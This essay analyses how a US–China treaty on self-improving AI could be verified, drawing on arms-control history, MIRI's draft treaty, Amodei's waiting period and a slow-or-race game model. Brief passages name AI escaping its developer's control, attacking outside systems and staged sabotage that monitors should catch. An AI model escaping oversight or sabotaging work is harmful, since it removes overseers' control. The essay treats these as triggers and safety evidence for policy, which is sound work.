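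Much of the argument was about definitions. The two sides disagreed about whether to count 70 missiles on old diesel submarines and whether a promise not to enlarge missile silos "significantly" should specify a figure of 10–15%. Knowing the exact number of submarines would not have settled either disagreement.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, did include agreed numbers. Its data memorandum, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 1,398 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles and 1,054 American ones. According to a history of the treaty, also posted by the Federation, the US relied on satellites and other intelligence for verification, not on this data, and the shared list helped both countries apply the treaty's categories in the same way.

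The negotiators also found a way to limit the number of warheads inside deployed missiles, which satellites couldn't see. Once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. This rule overcounted some missiles, but nobody had to look inside them. An AI agreement could similarly treat every copy of a model as having the most dangerous ability that any copy had shown in a test.

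Soviet negotiators sometimes lacked information about their own country's forces. In a conference transcript published by the National Security Archive, a former Soviet official recalls that "the military did not always tell us" the whole story. American diplomats negotiating over AI would be in a similar position if they had to learn about American companies from newspapers.

### Counting missiles and then inspecting them

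The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles. In March 1987 the US proposed extensive verification, and by July the Soviets had agreed in principle to exchange data and allow inspections, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). The final data memorandum, as posted by FAS, gives counts as of November 1, five weeks before the signing. The detailed numbers therefore came after both governments had largely decided they wanted a deal.

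In an updated version of the memorandum, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, and the US declared 846 at 31 sites, according to a history posted by FAS. Inspectors from the two countries then had 60 days to check the declarations. They recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items, and confirmed details such as the length and weight of each type of missile. They also kept permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. But inspectors could visit only certain places, and General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspections, described the system as "not an anytime/anywhere regime" in an interview quoted by FAS.

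The START I treaty of 1991 used a similar combination of data exchange and inspections for long-range nuclear weapons. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* describes the INF Treaty as an example for START I and later agreements.

Data exchange was only part of the reason for this success. *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin, 1990) attributes the new openness to a deep economic and political crisis, which led Mikhail Gorbachev to seek better relations with the West. Much of the Soviet military still confused verification with espionage. Technical preparation made it possible to use the opportunity but probably didn't create it.

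### How a false declaration exposed North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In May 1992 it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material, as the treaty required. It declared a small amount of plutonium and said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel at its new plant only once, in 1990.

Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and the composition of both depends on the history of the fuel. Inspectors took samples of each, and the agency's director, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). North Korea must have had plutonium that it hadn't declared and waste that it hadn't shown the inspectors. The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

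Inspectors also used the mismatch to decide where to look next. Separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is hard to hide. In September, North Korea had let two officials visit a building that it described as having one story. Satellite pictures from its construction showed a lower story, later hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. North Korea refused to let the agency take samples there. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) recounts that the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March, and the agency's board found it in violation in April.

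North Korea's false declaration was useful because it committed the country to several claims that had to fit together and that inspectors could test. Without a declaration, the samples would have been harder to interpret. A declaration about AI should likewise cover several related facts, such as chips, electricity use, training runs and the models in use, because anyone lying would have to make all of them consistent.

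The dispute also concerned events from before the inspectors arrived. The agency needed old operating records to clear up the inconsistencies, and North Korea didn't provide adequate ones. AI inspectors would have the same problem if companies had not kept their training records. Exposing a false declaration also doesn't necessarily stop a weapons program. The IAEA reported that its access had "further deteriorated" by December 1993, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

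### Biological reports that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1986 its members agreed to send one another annual reports on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they later expanded the reports to cover vaccine plants and past weapons programs. The reports were supposed to build confidence that everyone was complying.

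The Soviet Union sent reports while running the largest biological weapons program in history. The program employed tens of thousands of people, partly under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of it to Britain when he defected in 1989. Russia acknowledged the program only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

North Korea also filed a false declaration, but inspectors caught the problem within months because they could take samples. Under the biological convention, nobody had the right to visit a laboratory and compare it with the report. For most of the reporting system's history, fewer than half of the members sent a report in a typical year, and the rest faced no penalty.

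Honest countries could use the reports to explain laboratories that might otherwise look suspicious, but the reports were least informative about the country that mattered most. If the US and China exchanged unchecked reports about AI research, each would probably learn something when the other was honest, but neither could safely slow down based on them.

### Whether disclosure has to come first

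These cases suggest that governments can reach an agreement without first exchanging detailed facts if each can observe the restricted activity for itself. Governments could largely do so for atmospheric tests and missile silos, but not for underground tests in 1963, and no ban on underground tests followed for decades.

A treaty limiting the size of data centers could resemble SALT, because satellites can check compliance. Limiting how much research AI does would need a treaty closer to INF, with declarations and inspectors. Even then, the US and China could wait to exchange the most sensitive figures until they had agreed on the main terms.

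Technical work can't wait that long. The 1958 experts had to recommend a worldwide system after only one relevant test, and each later correction looked like a negotiating trick. They might have avoided some of this suspicion by publishing a range instead of a single threshold and agreeing in advance on how to revise it. AI measurements are about as immature now, as METR's wide range for Anthropic's speedup suggests. Scientists from both countries could work on common definitions and test each other's methods without revealing any company's results.

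### Where AI differs from missiles

Private ownership is probably the easiest difference to deal with. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private company, Hercules. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and requires governments to declare privately owned chemical plants and open them to international inspectors. Governments passed laws to make companies cooperate, and they would need to do the same for AI. A government that already collected reports from its own AI companies would have much less to set up.

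The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem. INF inspectors began work eight months after the date of the original counts, a delay that was manageable because missiles change little in that time. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than fourfold in eight months. A single declaration would soon be useless, so an AI treaty would need frequent updates and something more like the permanent monitors at the missile plants.

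Software also makes it harder to confirm that a country has given something up. Inspectors could watch workers destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but watching someone delete a model doesn't prove that no other copy exists. Software records are also easier to fake. North Korea couldn't easily change the composition of its nuclear waste to match its story, but a company could rewrite its computer logs unless it had already deposited digital fingerprints of them with an outside party.

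Stopping the visible activity does not necessarily stop the research either. From late 1958 to 1961, the US and the Soviet Union observed an informal pause in nuclear testing while they negotiated. The Soviets then resumed with their most extensive series of tests up to then. An American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. During a ban on large AI training runs, companies could similarly keep looking for better methods with small experiments and use them as soon as the ban ended.

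The commercial value of AI training methods may be the hardest difference from arms control to overcome. Inspectors could check a missile's length and weight without learning much about how to build it, but an AI training record can reveal the method itself. The arms treaties are still a useful precedent because they mostly required countries to disclose quantities and test results instead of designs. An AI treaty could do the same, though inspectors would have to examine the method to verify some of the claims.

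## How disclosed facts could enter a treaty on self-improving AI

The facts a government has to declare depend on what the treaty limits. A halt to large training runs can start from a list of computer chips, while a limit on AI-led research needs evidence from inside the companies. Either way, the treaty has to define what it covers and require an initial declaration to compare later reports with. It also has to specify which measured condition triggers a duty and who decides when that condition has been met.

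| Agreement | What it must define | Starting declaration | Trigger | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Which failures are serious | Contact points; what each country's companies must report at home | A model escapes its developer's control or attacks an outside system | Each government, for its own companies |
| Shared testing before internal use | A new model; internal use; the tests | Models in use and their scores | A company finishes a model that beats earlier ones by an agreed margin | A panel that both sides appoint |
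| Cap on the pace of progress | The measure and the old pace | Scores and dates of past models | Measured progress passes the cap | Technical experts who can update the tests |
| Limit on AI-led research | When AI leads a task | AI's current share of research, with work records | The share passes the limit | Inspectors who can question staff |
| Halt to large training runs | Training; the largest permitted run | Every large group of chips and its location | A run or an undeclared site above the limit | An international agency |

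### Incidents, tests and AI-led research

A government can warn another country only about incidents it knows of. Without a domestic reporting law, a president could promise China prompt warnings and then learn from the news that an AI had escaped. An incident agreement must also define "incident" broadly, because a definition limited to events that cause deaths or injuries would exclude the Hugging Face break-in.

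Shared testing would give more warning. The two governments could choose the tests together, run them on their own companies' models in guarded data centers, and exchange the scores without handing over any models. But a company could start using a model for research months before releasing it, so the duty to test has to begin with internal use. Both sides should appoint the panel that chooses the tests, because that choice has a lot of influence over who passes.

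A limit on AI-led research addresses self-improvement most directly, but its central definition is the weakest of the five. If the limit were 50%, Anthropic's figure of 26% would be well below it, but a foreign grader who counted more research as AI-led could put the company far over the limit even if its practices hadn't changed. A limit on research compute would be easier to check.

### Amodei's speed limit

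Amodei proposes a waiting period, which he describes as a speed limit, to slow self-improvement without measuring the pace of progress or AI's share of the work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main text of the proposal, which would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

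Dates are easier to check than growth rates. Each company would declare when it finished training a model, how the model scored, and when its researchers first used it to develop another one. It could also file cryptographic fingerprints of its access logs so that it couldn't change them later without detection.

The wording would need a lot of work before two rival governments could rely on it:

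- "Significantly greater" needs a number. Otherwise a company could build a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never have to wait.
- The clock needs a clear start. Companies often keep training a model in stages, and a half-finished model may already be useful for research.
- The ban needs a boundary between making models more capable and making them safer. Some research does both.
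- An American agency could lengthen the wait for American companies, but China would not let it do so for Chinese ones. A treaty could set a common minimum and require both governments to approve any increase.

Power readings probably wouldn't show inspectors which model a company was using, so they would depend on the logs and on staff interviews.

Even perfect compliance might not gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days.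 The wait needed may be longer, because in their results each extra day of waiting gains less than the one before.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström, who wants the company to stop unilaterally, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would gain only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. The trial could still help prepare for a treaty if Anthropic published how it decided when training had ended and which research the ban covered.

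Amodei proposed the speed limit as part of an American law. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI development, so Chinese officials may not see the speed limit as an offer to slow down together.

### Measurement error and a cap on progress

Suppose a treaty capped progress at twice the old pace, and inspectors could measure a company's progress about as well as METR measured Anthropic's. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval runs from 25% below the cap to 40% above it, so inspectors with the same result couldn't tell whether the company was complying comfortably or seriously breaking the treaty.

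If the interval keeps the same proportions, its low end is about 0.79 times the estimate and its high end about 1.47 times. Inspectors who want to be confident of a violation need the low end to be above 2. For confidence that the company has complied, they need the high end to be below 2. The estimates they need are therefore

$$\frac{2}{1.5/1.9} \approx 2.53 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{2.8/1.9} \approx 1.36$$

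Any estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 would leave the two governments arguing. Lowering the cap would only move the disputed range.

Negotiators could set two triggers. An estimate above 1.4 might require a country to explain itself and admit inspectors, while an estimate above 2.5 would require it to slow down. The first duty is a small burden if the alarm is false. But a company whose true pace was 2.5 would have a roughly even chance of avoiding the second trigger, so the treaty would enforce a much looser cap than the one it states. If better tests cut the error to 10% either way, the disputed range would shrink to about 1.8 to 2.2, and a cap of 2 would become reasonable.

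The two countries would also have to agree on the old pace. If one country's models had been improving by 10 points a year and the other's by 15, a limit of twice the old pace would allow the first 20 points a year and the second 30, so the country that had been moving faster would get the looser limit. A common cap in points per year would avoid this, but only if both countries used the same tests.

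### MIRI's halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop progress toward superintelligence. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers illustrative wording and describes its numbers as guesses. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to show that someone broke a limit.

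The main limits are on compute:

- No one may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, or further train an existing model with more than 10²³.
- A country must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, including the training code. A new international agency can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

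Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to register these chips, listing their location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If the agency can't tell what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off.

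Declarations of compute matter most for a limit on large training runs, because these need a lot of chips whichever algorithm they use. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has, and can confirm that none of them is doing prohibited training, don't need to know how its best models work. Chip counts aren't enough to verify a cap on progress, because two companies with identical chips may improve at very different rates. Inspectors would have to look at results and sometimes at the methods behind them.

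The cluster limit follows from the same arithmetic. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden site with 1,000 would take 29 days. The register therefore has to be nearly complete, although sites with only 1,000 chips are hard to find. The limits also leave a gap, because 16 H100s could reach the lower limit for further training in about six months without having to be in a declared facility.

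Over time, better training methods let a run of the same size produce a more capable model, so MIRI's draft also restricts research into such methods and into more efficient chips. The agency would classify this research as banned or monitored. It could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and put auditors inside some organizations. These rules would be much harder to enforce than the chip register, and more intrusive. But the register would make enforcement mistakes less dangerous, because someone who found a better method in secret would still need chips to use it.

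Under the draft, most of what countries disclose would stay confidential. The agency would not share information about declared training runs unless it found a violation, in which case it would give the other members enough information to judge for themselves.

The United States and China may object most to the council that would judge violations. It would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, none with a veto. A majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The council could respond to a violation with sanctions or more monitoring. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities, including those of countries that never joined. A government that feared a false accusation would want very good rules of evidence before it accepted these terms.

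### What Anthropic says a pause needs

In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A credible agreement would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

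Anthropic did not answer those three questions. Scientific American said the proposal had few specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". These statements may be compatible if he was ruling out a long halt and the company was describing a short one. Other governments would still want to know which kind of halt Anthropic would support.

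MIRI's draft and Amodei's speed limit are both clearer about what triggers a restriction and who can change it. In MIRI's draft, a compute limit triggers the duty to stop, the agency can change the limit, and the council settles disputes. Under the speed limit, the wait starts when training ends and lasts a set number of days, unless a national agency extends it.

Ending a pause well may be harder than starting one. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A vague condition such as "when models are safe" could keep the pause going forever or let the more impatient country claim too early that it had been met. The two countries could instead agree in advance on the evidence each would have to see, such as tests showing that monitors catch a given share of staged sabotage. Companies would need to disclose those results throughout the pause, because a chip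 register doesn't show progress on safety.

### When disclosure would change a government's decision

A simple game shows how verified facts could help two countries slow down. Each chooses to slow or race without knowing what the other will do. These are the payoffs to one of them, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers:

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | 4 | 0 |
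| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Let $p$ be the chance, in its view, that the other country slows. Slowing is then worth $4p$ on average, and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, or $2 + p$. Slowing is the better choice only if

$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Both countries would do best if they slowed together. But a government that saw a 50% chance of the other slowing would race, because its expected payoff would be 2.5 from racing and 2 from slowing.

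Now suppose that inspectors visit. A country that has slowed always passes, and one that is secretly racing passes a quarter of the time. If the other country passes, the chance that it has slowed rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 80\%$$

Slowing is now worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the government slows. An unverified declaration would not have changed its mind, because a country secretly racing would have made the same declaration.

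Inspections have to be better when trust is lower. They need to catch more than half of cheaters if a government's estimate, before inspections, of the chance that the other side will slow is 50%, and more than 87.5% if it is 20%. Fast detection also helps because a government that discovers cheating quickly can start racing again before it falls far behind. If that raised the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1, the government would need only a 50% chance that the other side would slow to justify slowing.

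If racing alone is instead worth 5, racing is worth $2 + 3p$, and slowing would be better only if $p$ were above 2, which is impossible. Even a government certain that the other would slow would prefer to race, because it would get 5 rather than 4. Disclosure alone can't solve this, so the treaty also needs penalties.

An expected penalty of 2 for racing alone would lower its payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the original game. The penalty itself would have to be 4 if inspectors caught half of cheaters, but only 2.5 if they caught 80%. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, which governments may find easier to accept than the military action in MIRI's draft.

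Nobody knows whether the United States or China would benefit more from continuing AI development while the other paused than from pausing together. Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", which suggests that continuing alone has a large benefit. Evidence that even the winner would probably lose control of its AI would reduce that benefit. So facts about danger could matter as much as facts about compliance, and a government that believed the danger was real might need less persuading that its rival would keep a deal.

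The game also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies and their governments often want different things. It lets each country choose only once, whereas in real negotiations each could wait for the other to go first.

### The diplomacy so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, the least demanding item on the list. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings in New York beforehand. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries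 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel lacks most of what an incident agreement needs. Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by November 17 neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

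Differences in terminology could also cause trouble. The American announcement refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese announcement refers to AI. MIRI's draft uses almost the same term as the American announcement, but for something that could destroy humanity. A treaty would need one definition that meant the same thing in English and Chinese.

China's public position is compatible with a treaty but commits China to very little. Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The official account, carried in the state-run China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the talks before the summit as candid, in-depth and constructive. The agreed wording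 covers risks, benefits and incidents but includes no promise to slow down.

On September 21, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries by the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but neither the United States nor China.

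The statement called for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This last function is a mild trigger, since it obliges states only to meet. The statement doesn't specify the thresholds or say whether deployment includes a company's own use of a model.

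Two days later, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Heads of leading AI companies asked the UN to regulate the technology, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, welcomed the leaders' interest but wanted practical measures (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

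In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), supported a request from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Türk wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Brakel also called for investment in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China, and warned governments not to shield companies from liability.

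On November 9, policymakers, researchers and developers committed in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. That framework could supply some of the shared definitions that the hotline lacks. Later that month, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the US–China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a sensible next step if the two governments also covered models that companies never release.

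### From national reports to inspections

Governments could build up to a treaty in stages, overlapping them where possible, since AI may advance too quickly for them to finish each stage before starting the next.

1. **Confidential national reports.** Each government requires its own companies to report incidents, unreleased models, compute and research automation. Neither side gives the other anything yet. This stage fails if Congress passes no law, or if China's rules continue to leave out AI that companies use only internally.
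2. **Shared definitions.** Scientists from both countries agree on what counts as an incident, a training run and a new model. They practice their tests on public models, whose scores reveal no secrets. Talks could stall if each government favors the measure on which its own companies look slower or safer.
3. **A working incident channel.** Both sides name the people who will answer, set deadlines, and rehearse with invented incidents. The danger comes with the first real warning. If the other side uses it to justify sanctions or a cyberattack, there may not be a second one.
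4. **Matching declarations.** The countries start with large data centers and chips, then add the dates and scores of frontier models. To avoid going first, each could lodge a fingerprint of its declaration, after which both would open them together. A false entry that satellites could expose might end the process, but it would also warn the other side before it had given up anything important.
5. **Inspections and limits.** Inspectors check the declarations before any limit takes effect. The first limit should be one they can measure, such as a maximum training run or a minimum wait before internal use. A cap on progress can follow if the tests become accurate enough.

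Moving from declarations to inspections is probably the hardest step politically. With declarations alone, each government can stop cooperating after showing the other little more than quantities. Inspections may bring foreign inspectors close to the most valuable secrets of a country's companies, and leaders will have to defend that at home before they can point to any benefit. They could make this step easier by starting with one data center in each country and agreeing on what the inspectors may take away.

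AI could advance too quickly for governments to complete these steps. MIRI's draft allows 120 days for the first chip register alone, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Governments could save time by negotiating an emergency version now, with a list of sites to inspect and a short pause that both leaders could activate by agreement. They would still need to decide beforehand what evidence would justify activating the pause, because a dispute over whether the trigger was real could last longer than the planned pause.
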